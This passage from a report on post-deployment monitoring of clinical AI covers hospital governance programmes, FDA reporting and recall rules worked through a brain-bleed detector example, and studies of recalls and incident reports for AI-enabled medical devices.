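One of Stanford's tools uses a language model to identify inpatients who might benefit from hospice care. Stanford started with a pilot. After the launch, it reviewed all three kinds of measure, which led it to expand the tool's use.

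The other model screens Stanford Medicine's primary care patients for peripheral artery disease, in which arteries in the limbs become clogged. Stanford Medicine says the disease often goes undiagnosed. According to OwnYourAI, the impact review found that some steps after the prediction were falling short of their targets. Staff changed the workflow, and more of the patients then got the tests they needed. An accuracy check alone might have missed this, because a model can identify the right patients without anyone following up. The programme also allows Stanford to retire underperforming tools, according to the summary, which gives no example of a retired tool.

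Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, said at a webinar in January 2026 that top executives there sit on the AI committees instead of waiting for reports. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Stanford has a chief data scientist but deliberately has no chief AI officer, because making AI work is "not one person's job".

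Stanford gives low-risk tools less attention. Its chief data scientist, Nigam Shah, said that software for transcribing a Zoom meeting would not need the full assessment, according to *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. This leaves more time for riskier tools, but the hospital has to notice if staff start using a low-risk tool for something more serious, such as transcribing a consultation.

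Most of the evidence that Stanford's programme works comes from the people who run it. It shows that monitoring has led to decisions, which the national surveys cannot show. But no published study compares the number of faults found at Stanford with the number found at a similar hospital without such a programme.

### Two other programmes

The University of California, San Francisco, used an expert panel to decide what to measure. Panellists scored each proposed measure and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility, according to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*. Groups from several disciplines then worked out where the data would come from and how to analyse them. This process avoids plans that nobody can carry out, but it can also exclude something important because it is hard to measure, such as how many cases a tool misses among patients who never have a confirmatory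 test.

Duke's health system in North Carolina monitors use closely. Its tool Scout answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and links each claim to the source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) uses logs to track how adoption grew and which tasks clinicians gave Scout, but does not retest how well Scout performs them. Usage logs take little effort to collect because the software creates them automatically. They can show that clinicians rely on a tool more each month, which makes its accuracy more important, but they can't show whether its answers are still right.

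### Staff and cost

Few hospitals have published what monitoring costs. IHI says most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. Scientific American quotes Shah asking whether AI would still be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. He was asking about the total cost of AI, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for monitoring.

Hospitals with AI reported using it for about nine purposes in 2025. If each purpose involved one tool, and the three people in IHI's model each spent two hours a month on each tool, monitoring would take about 650 hours a year, or roughly a third of a full-time job. This rough minimum covers looking at the results. Linking predictions to patients' outcomes and having clinicians read samples of AI-written text would take much longer.

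Clinicians' time is probably the hardest resource to find for monitoring. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes the monitoring of an AI agent built into the health record. Criteria that clinicians wrote for grading the agent's answers cost about 1,000 times as much as criteria written by a language model, and the paper identifies the availability of experts as the main limit on how much a hospital can evaluate. A hospital under pressure to save money will be tempted to have one language model write the criteria for grading another, and those criteria could leave out the errors a clinician would look for.

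Good records can save some of this time. The same system stores each prompt and response along with any error, so staff can tell whether a bad answer came from the model, wrongly configured data or a brief connection failure. Without such records, a data scientist might spend days investigating a model when the problem was a data feed.

### Voluntary schemes

Hospitals can get some help from shared standards. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, published guidance on using AI responsibly. It has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should monitor AI tools after introducing them, monitor riskier tools more closely, and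 share reports of safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them.

The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation. Hospitals also do not have to register to follow it, which makes it hard to know how many do. The guidance does not settle who in a hospital should do the work. CHAI's separate *Responsible AI Guide* (2025) does not settle this either, but says that future versions will "more crisply identify who is responsible for what actions" as CHAI's members reach agreement.

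The American College of Radiology has gone further for imaging. Under its recognition programme, ARCH-AI, which began in 2024, the college asks radiology departments to set up a governance group, keep an inventory of their AI, document how they chose and tested it, and monitor its performance. Departments can monitor performance through the college's registry, Assess-AI, which collects AI results and compares them with radiologists' reports.

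The registry may be the most useful part for a small department. A department that sees five brain bleeds a month cannot easily tell from its own cases whether its AI has got worse, but it can use the registry to see whether its results differ from those of other departments with the same software. Like other checks based on radiologists' reports, the registry cannot include bleeds that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The college's accreditation for imaging AI began only in late 2026, so it is too early to tell whether accredited departments find more faults than others.

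## What must manufacturers, hospitals and the FDA do after a device is cleared?

The Joint Commission's AI guidance and the radiology registry are voluntary, but federal law also imposes duties on manufacturers and hospitals. These duties apply to AI-enabled medical devices just as they do to infusion pumps. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) describes how the FDA built its system for devices that stay the same after sale.

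These rules are harder to apply to a loss of accuracy than to a broken pump. Suppose a hospital uses an FDA-cleared device that flags brain bleeds on CT scans and has a labeled sensitivity of 90%. The hospital then buys a new scanner, and sensitivity falls to 80%. With 20 bleeds a month, the device now misses about four instead of two. A radiologist still reads every scan, and nobody has identified a patient who was harmed. Whether anyone has to report the drop depends on who knows about it and how they interpret it.

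### What manufacturers must report

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who reports what. The main duties of manufacturers and hospitals are as follows.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | A malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
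| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | A death that staff suspect is related to the device | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury related to the device | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A yearly summary of its reports of deaths and serious injuries | FDA | 1 January |

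If no one is injured, the brain-bleed device could only come under the malfunction rule. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* gives the usual definition of a malfunction, which is a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise work as intended. The specifications include every claim on the label, so a device labeled as catching 90% of bleeds that catches only 80% seems to fit.

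The manufacturer might argue that the 90% describes a study done before sale, not a promise about every scanner in every hospital. It could also blame chance, which would be reasonable at first. If the device catches 16 of 20 bleeds in a month, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100 over five months, the range is 71% to 87%, which excludes 90%, so chance is no longer a good explanation.

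A malfunction is reportable only if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Under the Texas policy, a malfunction is reportable when the chance of such harm "is not remote", or when the device loses diagnostic effectiveness in a way that could contribute to it. An untreated brain bleed can kill. The manufacturer could argue that a missing flag only means a longer wait, because a radiologist reads every scan, but that argument is weaker if emergency doctors treat a missing flag as an all-clear. The manufacturer should probably report the drop, though it would have some grounds for not doing so.

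The 30 days start only when the manufacturer learns of the problem. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the information can come from any source, so either a published study or a hospital's email could start the 30 days. The manufacturer must then investigate the cause of the event and report whatever it could find out by contacting the hospital or testing the device. Because this duty applies only after a reportable event, it doesn't require the manufacturer to measure sensitivity at each hospital in case it has dropped.

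### Complaints about single errors

Manufacturers must also keep a file of complaints and evaluate whether each one is reportable. The FDA defines a complaint broadly, as any written, electronic or spoken communication that alleges a deficiency in a device's quality, safety, performance or similar features. The detailed requirements changed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA's quality rules incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, according to the agency's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016, since updated). *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, lists complaint handling and feedback among the top problems that FDA inspectors have recorded under the new rules.

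Even a company that handles complaints well can miss a drop in sensitivity. When a doctor complains about one missed bleed, the company can correctly conclude that the device is working as specified, because some misses are expected. If 50 hospitals each report two missed bleeds, the company has 100 complaints but still can't calculate the sensitivity, because it doesn't know how many bleeds the device caught. A rise in complaints could mean that sensitivity has dropped, or just that the company has more customers.

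### What hospitals must report

According to the FDA's page, hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, even those likely to cause death or serious injury if repeated. They may report them through MedWatch, the agency's reporting programme. The hospital in the example therefore has no duty to tell anyone about the drop, and no FDA reporting rule requires it to measure sensitivity. But Medicare rules require it to inspect its infusion pumps whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

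The table applies the rules to several versions of the example.

| Situation | Must the hospital report? | Must the manufacturer report? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured the drop | No | No |
| The hospital has measured it but told nobody | No | No |
| The hospital has told the manufacturer | No | Yes, if the drop is a malfunction likely to cause serious harm if repeated |
| A patient is seriously injured and staff connect this with the device | Yes, to the manufacturer | Yes, to the FDA |
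| A patient dies and staff suspect the device | Yes, to the manufacturer and the FDA | Yes, to the FDA |

Emailing the manufacturer may be the most effective way for a hospital to get a problem addressed, because the email counts as a complaint and the company has to evaluate it. The email should give rates, such as "90 of 100 bleeds caught before the new scanner and 80 of 100 afterwards", because a report of a single missed bleed is much easier to dismiss.

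The last two rows depend on someone connecting a patient's harm to the AI. When a patient dies of a brain bleed, the bleed is an obvious explanation, so staff may not check whether the AI failed to flag the scan. A hospital could routinely check this when it reviews deaths after a missed or late diagnosis.

### When a repair counts as a recall

Separate rules apply when the manufacturer fixes a device. Federal regulations define a correction as the repair, modification, adjustment, relabelling or inspection of a device where it is used. This would cover retraining a model or changing an alert threshold. Manufacturers must promptly report a correction to the FDA if it reduces a risk to health or remedies a violation of the law caused by the device. They don't have to report a change that only improves performance or quality, but they must keep a record of every correction.

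The definition of "risk to health" includes temporary harm and cases where the probability of serious harm is remote. A manufacturer could therefore decide that the drop to 80% was not a reportable malfunction because it was not likely enough to hurt anyone, and still have to report the update that fixes it.

There is also plenty of room to disagree about whether an update is a correction or an improvement. An update that raises sensitivity from 90% to 93% also means fewer missed bleeds, but a company would probably call it an ordinary improvement. The update from 80% back to 90% looks like a correction because the device had fallen short of its label. A company that never accepts that the device fell short can describe both updates as improvements.

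A company might also try to classify the update as routine servicing, which is exempt and includes scheduled calibration. That would probably fail for an update sent to every customer, because the rules don't count unexpected repairs or identical repairs to many units as routine servicing. A yearly recalibration for one hospital, agreed in advance, would be more likely to qualify.

The reporting rules for corrections cover manufacturers and importers, so they don't apply when a hospital lowers the alert threshold itself. The change may solve that hospital's problem, but another hospital with the same AI and the same new scanner hears nothing about it.

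### What the FDA can do

The FDA can ask a manufacturer for more information about a reported event, and its inspectors can look at the company's complaint files. For some moderate- and high-risk devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to cause serious harm, it can also order the manufacturer to conduct postmarket surveillance under an agency-approved plan. The regulation on these orders, published in the eCFR, defines failure to include any deviation from a device's performance specifications, so a loss of sensitivity could qualify.

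Most recalls are voluntary. The FDA may order a recall if a company fails to recall a device that is defective or presents a risk of injury, according to RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*.

These powers are considerable, but the FDA needs a reason to use them. In the brain-bleed example, the manufacturer may not know about the drop, and the hospital doesn't have to report it. The FDA could learn of it from a research paper, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model, but that took about three years.

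Congress has asked whether the FDA needs more authority to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment. The Congressional Research Service reports that lawmakers gave the agency 90 days from the passage of its 2026 budget to assess this and identify any legal changes it needs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify such changes.

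### Updates agreed in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a cleared device generally has to send the FDA a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer skip this step for updates that the FDA agreed to when it authorised the device. Congress passed the law allowing these plans in 2022, and the current FDA guidance on them for AI devices dates from August 2025.

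A plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The plan for the brain-bleed device might let the company retrain the model on images from new scanners, but release a new version only if it reaches 90% sensitivity on a set of test scans from every make of scanner. If the company wants the device to detect skull fractures too, it needs a new application because that change falls outside the plan.

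The FDA can require a plan to include performance requirements, new labelling and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. In its guidance, the agency also asks manufacturers to explain how they will monitor the device in real use after an update. A company could satisfy this by comparing the AI's output with radiologists' reports at a group of hospitals for several months after each release.

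But a change control plan mainly manages changes that the manufacturer makes, so a company that never updates its model could have a plan and never use it. In the example, the hospital changed its scanner and the AI stayed the same. The plan would help the company fix the problem quickly once it knew, perhaps saving months of waiting for a new clearance, but might not help the company discover it.

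The plan also doesn't remove the other duties. An update that reduces a risk to health can still be a reportable correction, even if the FDA agreed to that type of update years earlier. Hospitals may receive new versions more often and will need to retest each one.

### The unfinished guidance on monitoring

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices deals with monitoring more directly. It recommends that manufacturers who rely on monitoring to control a device's risks describe their monitoring plan when they apply to sell it. The plan should cover how the company will collect data, detect changes in performance and look for causes, such as a different mix of patients. It should also explain how the company will correct problems and tell users about its findings.

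Such a plan could catch the drop in the example, particularly if the company compared results between scanners. But the draft does not require every manufacturer to have one, and even the final guidance would only make recommendations, not create a new legal duty. The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, supported the draft and called it a critical step towards continuous oversight.

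The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, 21 months after the draft was issued.

### Should the FDA require monitoring?

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The FDA received more than 100, according to MedTech Dive. Manufacturers mostly opposed new requirements, while hospitals wanted manufacturers to do more.

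Manufacturers mainly argued that existing rules already cover monitoring. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) cited the parts of ISO 13485 on gathering feedback, handling complaints, dealing with products that don't meet their specifications, and making improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said that manufacturers already review device logs and complaints. AdvaMed, the largest industry group to comment, warned that duplicate or overly detailed requirements could harm safety and innovation.

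Cost is a more serious objection than duplication. A start-up with five customers can't spread the expense of a monitoring team the way a large company with hundreds of customers can. The law firm ArentFox Schiff argues in *Beyond the Algorithm* that regulating AI throughout its life creates barriers to entry and concentrates the market. If small companies gave up, hospitals would have fewer products to choose from and would depend even more on the biggest vendors.

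The claim that existing rules are enough is harder to accept, because the rules require a company to collect and act on feedback, and silent failures produce very little. The Scottish breast-screening staff, for example, would have had nothing to complain about when the X-ray machines' software changed.

MDMA also suggested that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale. Software that keeps learning carries extra risks, but exempting locked models would exclude many of the failures that researchers have documented. The Scottish AI's recall rate tripled even though the software was a fixed version, and the veterans' risk score was also locked.

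Hospitals, by contrast, want vendors to do the monitoring. AHA (2025), the American Hospital Association's summary of its comments, asks for vendor standards based on a device's risk, which could range from periodic retesting to continuous monitoring. The association argued that hospitals can find it hard to spot flaws in a "black box", and that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor devices. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not clinicians, to be responsible for monitoring.

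Hospitals and manufacturers each have a financial reason to avoid this work, but the hospitals have a good case for giving manufacturers the main responsibility. A manufacturer can compare the same version across many sites, but it needs live data from them, as Google had in the London breast-screening study. A duty on manufacturers would therefore have to come with a duty on hospitals to share results, or at least a contract that requires them to.

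The association also wanted the FDA to focus on diagnosis and treatment rather than on decision support or administrative tools. Focusing on the riskiest devices is sensible, but the best-documented failure in an American hospital involved a sepsis model, which many people would call decision support.

Manufacturers and hospitals are closer on method than on who should pay. Manufacturers want an approach based on risk and existing rules. In its letter, the AHA also warns against a separate framework and wants monitoring to fit the existing routes to market. The FDA could meet both requests by explaining what counts as adequate feedback for an AI device under the quality rules. For a high-risk device, for example, it could expect the company to estimate sensitivity at a sample of hospitals every year.

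A better incident report form might be an easier first step. The American Hospital Association complained that the FDA's form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for problems specific to AI, such as biased or invented output. With such categories, the FDA could find similar cases faster, though hospitals would still have no duty to report malfunctions.

Some commenters wanted the FDA to consider more than accuracy. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, said that patients experience AI errors as extra appointments and tests and as confusion about their care, and that these rarely appear in official reports. Dan Noyes, who advises on healthcare AI and has a chronic illness, wanted companies to disclose when they update a model. The American Medical Informatics Association proposed in its *Washington Download* (2025) that institutions share data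 for combined reports.

### The dispute over generative devices

The same argument came up again in autumn 2026, when the FDA collected comments on its discussion paper about generative AI devices. Patients, healthcare providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

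ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also wanted manufacturers to be accountable. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the group supported change control plans and joint federal-state "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision.

The developer can test the underlying model better than anyone else, especially a doctor who checks one draft report at a time. But the hospital may have written the prompt, chosen the reference documents or connected the tool to its own records. If a hospital employee edits the prompt and the tool starts to leave out allergies, the developer may never find out. A fair rule would make the developer responsible for the product as supplied and the hospital responsible for any changes it makes. Both would need a record of which version and prompt produced each output to establish who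 was responsible for an error.

RAPS reports that the FDA's outside advisers suggested a central database to collect users' reports of generative AI errors, similar to the FDA's existing database for device problems. They also wanted a measure of whether a model stays accurate over time. The FDA plans to publish draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal year 2027.

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

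On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to Health Data Management, Marcus Schabacker had mentioned the contract at a conference in November but did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

The plan includes a Clinical AI Advisory Group of American hospitals and an analysis of 12 months of data from devices in use (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). ECRI will publish the results in evaluation reports and on interactive public dashboards. According to a Taiwanese news report (康, 2026, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款*), ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, and regulators, manufacturers and hospitals will be able to use the online tool.

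ECRI is still recruiting hospitals for the project and will continue until March 2027, Yesil reports. If it starts collecting data only then, it will not have a full year of results before March 2028.

Combining hospital data with laboratory tests is promising because each can find faults that the other would miss. A laboratory can show that a new version of an AI is worse than the old one, but it would probably miss a problem with one hospital's new scanner. Data from many hospitals could reveal that problem if the hospitals record which equipment they use and supply confirmed diagnoses as well as the AI's output.

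ECRI will have to choose a few devices from the more than 1,600 that the FDA has authorised, and its findings will apply best to hospitals like those that volunteer. Large hospitals with data teams will find it easiest to take part, although small ones need the help more. ECRI could partly correct for this by recruiting rural hospitals and paying for the work.

Manufacturers may not welcome outside testing. In an earlier policy paper, AdvaMed questioned whether independent laboratories would add anything to FDA oversight. It said they could raise costs, put data and trade secrets at risk, and lack the clinical knowledge to judge a device, according to 24x7's *AdvaMed unveils AI policy roadmap to guide medtech regulation and innovation*. The last concern is reasonable for a laboratory working alone but weaker for ECRI, which has long experience testing devices and will have hospitals to advise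 it. The contract does not change the reporting rules, so hospitals outside the project will have no new duty to report a drop in accuracy.

### Software outside the FDA's rules

All of these duties apply only if the software is a medical device. If a sepsis model is decision-support software of the kind Congress excluded from the definition of a medical device, its maker does not have to keep complaint files for the FDA, report malfunctions or tell the agency about corrections. Suppose this model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% and a patient dies after it fails to raise an alert. The FDA's device-reporting rules do not require anyone to report the death, even if staff are certain that the model contributed.

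Hospitals can still tell the company or voluntarily report the event to ECRI, whose patient safety organisation has collected more than 8 million reports of safety events of all kinds. A contract may also require the vendor to fix faults or notify customers. But the hospital would have to negotiate those terms, and a small hospital has little bargaining power with the company that supplies its entire record system.

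In April 2026, ECRI raised a related gap with Congress. It criticised the lack of compulsory reporting for unregulated products, such as wellness devices that measure blood pressure or glucose (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency for Digital Health*). ECRI proposed a public classification system to help people tell these products from validated medical devices, and called for more transparency about decision support. Similar labels in a hospital's record system would at least show staff which of the hospital's models the FDA has reviewed.

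The usual system of clearance before marketing is a poor fit for models that a hospital builds and uses only on its own patients, because the hospital isn't selling them. Full device regulation could also stop useful work, since few hospitals could afford an application for each model and another for each major change.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported his proposal.

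Academic centres are a reasonable place to start because they have the staff to test a model and the patient records to test it on. Instead of FDA clearance, rules for their own models could require a silent trial before use, a named person in charge and yearly accuracy figures. Congress would also have to decide what counts as a hospital's own model. Epic supplies the second version of its sepsis model, but each hospital trains it on local records, so the company and the hospital could each argue that the other was responsible for its accuracy. A university hospital might also give its model to a small hospital nearby, where the patients are different and nobody has the skills to check it.

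## What do recalls and incident reports reveal, and what do they miss?

Manufacturers and hospitals report device malfunctions, injuries and deaths to the FDA, which puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE. The agency keeps a separate database of recalls, which range from software updates to the removal of a machine. Several research teams have searched these databases for devices on the FDA's AI list. Manufacturers have recalled about one AI device in 20, mostly for ordinary faults in software or hardware. The published examples hardly ever describe a model that lost accuracy because its patients or data had changed.

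### How many AI devices manufacturers have recalled

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the 950 devices then on the AI list with the recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). The researchers counted 182 recall events, treating each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single recall covering five related products counts as five.

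Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted each recalled device once and found 43 among 903 devices (4.8%). Lee's list has 47 more devices and 17 more recalled devices, but the extra devices probably account for only a few of the extra recalled ones. Ren and colleagues describe their recalled devices as "formally withdrawn from the market", so they may have used a narrower definition of a recall that left out some corrections and updates.

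| Study | Devices | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | Each pairing of a recall number and a device | 182 events, 60 devices |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Each recalled device once | 43 devices |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | Recalls of each device | 113 recalls, 40 devices |

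A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the figures from Lee and colleagues. But the share of devices recalled is similar in all three studies, so 6.3% is plausible.

Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This is partly because many AI devices are new. A device cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its fourth year by November 2024. But the early peak seems to be real, because it remains when Lee and colleagues allow for different lengths of follow-up. They estimate that 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two years, and 0.9% a year in the two after that. Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall, which fits this pattern.

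A fault that leads to a recall within months was probably there when the device went on sale. Drift can also begin early, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, but changes in patients and treatment usually take longer. If drift caused many recalls, one would expect more recalls among older devices.

A recall can also take years to complete. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 events were still unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

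### Which devices get recalled

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In the raw figures from Ren and colleagues, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study, 2.6% of those that had one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents lacked this information.

The link is weaker after adjusting for other differences between the devices. Ren and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 1.39 for missing study information, meaning that at any given time devices without this information were 39% more likely to have a recall than devices with a study. But the 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, the value for no difference. They still treat missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard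 was higher.

Hardware made a much clearer difference. Manufacturers recalled 29 of the 239 products that combine software with a device (12.1%), compared with 14 of the 664 standalone software products (2.1%). The adjusted hazard ratio was 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66).

Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their result. A CT scanner with an AI feature might reach the market without a clinical study and later be recalled for a faulty lock. The missing study would then look like a warning sign, although it had nothing to do with the fault. The same problem affects their finding that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investor pressure may lead to rushed launches, but many large scanner manufacturers are also publicly traded.

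The recall rate for standalone software is low partly because software has no locks or batteries to fail. But manufacturers can also fix software with updates that they do not label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software version updates. Some of these updates may have corrected a loss of accuracy, but the figure does not show how many.

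### Recalls without a warning in the databases

Ren and colleagues also checked whether each device appeared in MAUDE or in European field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about a corrective action. They searched the websites of regulators in 18 countries and found 179 relevant notices after removing duplicates.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled in the US |
|---|---|---|
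| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no report or notice in either source. The number with no warning before the recall may be higher, because the researchers counted everything published up to August 2024, including any reports or notices that appeared after the recall. A European notice may even announce the same correction as the American recall.

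In the *Benefit-Risk Reporting* study, 26 of the 40 recalled devices (65%) had no report in MAUDE. The share in Ren's table is similar, at 29 of 43 (67%), if one ignores the European notices.

Neither study shows how manufacturers discovered these faults. They may have found some in their own tests, during servicing, or from complaints they judged not serious enough to report. Anyone watching only the public databases would have had no warning of at least half of the recalls.

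A report is still a good reason to look more closely at a device. Manufacturers recalled 21 of the 77 devices (27%) that appeared in at least one source, compared with 3% of the rest. Searching both sources also helps, because searching only MAUDE would have missed 25 of the 77 devices, and searching only the European notices would have missed 36.

Combining the sources takes a lot of work, however. For *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) searched American, European and Australian databases for incidents involving AI devices. Most of the databases do not label devices as AI, and a product may have different names in different countries. Automated language processing was not accurate enough, so people had to screen the records. The team compares the resulting picture of safety to "driving a car in severe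 fog".

### What the incident reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Its data cover 823 devices and 943 reports, of which 857 describe malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths.

A few products account for most of the reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies bacteria and other microbes has 319, and DarioHealth's home blood glucose monitor has 275. Together they account for 63% of the 943 reports. The paper says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This is hard to reconcile with its own table, in which the four most reported product types account for 776 reports, or 82%. Even at 82%, the database contains very little about most AI devices.

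The two companies may be more diligent about reporting, as Babic and colleagues point out, so their products are not necessarily worse than others.

Many reports also lack basic information.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
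| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The difference between the columns may have little to do with AI. Nearly two-thirds of the AI reports come from two products, so those companies' reporting habits can explain much of the difference. For example, patients use the glucose monitor at home, and the company sometimes got no answer when it asked them for details.

The missing location is a particular problem for AI because a tool can fail at one hospital and work well at another. In the Scottish breast-screening case, plotting the recall rate for each X-ray machine revealed the fault. Nobody could make that comparison using reports that do not record where events happened.

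The reports' classifications can mislead too. Both reports classified as deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither identified the device as the cause. In a report classified as an injury, a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis and later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the wrong result to a mistake by one of its analysts, not to the software. The hospital monitoring platform WAVE has only two reports, both classified as malfunctions, but in each case it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill a patient if it happened again.

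### Do the recalls and reports concern accuracy?

Lee and colleagues classified 109 of their 182 recall events as diagnostic or measurement errors. This category describes what went wrong for the user. Many different faults can produce a wrong diagnosis or measurement, so the count doesn't establish that most recalls involve inaccurate AI.

The *Benefit-Risk Reporting* study gives an example of such faults for each of its 40 recalled devices. The examples include flipped images, scans from the wrong patient, incorrect reference ranges and an underestimated radiation dose. Software problems caused 75% of the study's 113 recalls, but these problems were mostly ordinary programming and data errors.

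Low sensitivity is the example for only one of the 40 devices. In another case, the chemical supplies for a laboratory test gave a weak signal and caused false negatives. This resembles drift because the inputs had changed, but the manufacturer could trace the problem to a faulty product. None of the examples describes a model that became less accurate because the patients or clinical practice had changed. The table could leave out a few such cases because it gives only one example per device, but they are clearly not a common reason for recalls.

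Incident reports show a similar pattern. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 events in MAUDE, of which 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed and 11% involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithms. A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (republished by Tuoi Tre News, 2026), found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

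These percentages reflect what people report, which may differ from what goes wrong. A technician can see when a scan fails to load, but not when the share of brain bleeds the AI misses rises from 10% to 20%.

Incident reports are better at revealing misuse, because users can describe what they did. One person with a glucose monitor, for example, had used an expired test strip. Ren and colleagues found that problems with use were the type most often reported for recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43, compared with 11 for software problems and 10 for wrong or unexpected output.

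The data show only that these devices had both a recall and a report of a problem with use. The two may be unrelated, so the claim in the paper's summary that use-related problems most often "triggered" recalls goes beyond the data. The estimated hazard ratio of 3.33 is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.97 to 10.71.

### The TruDi surgical navigation system

The Reuters investigation examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

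The system had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly showed an instrument in the wrong place. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries, and one also argues that the system was safer without it.

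Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during operations in which something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them.

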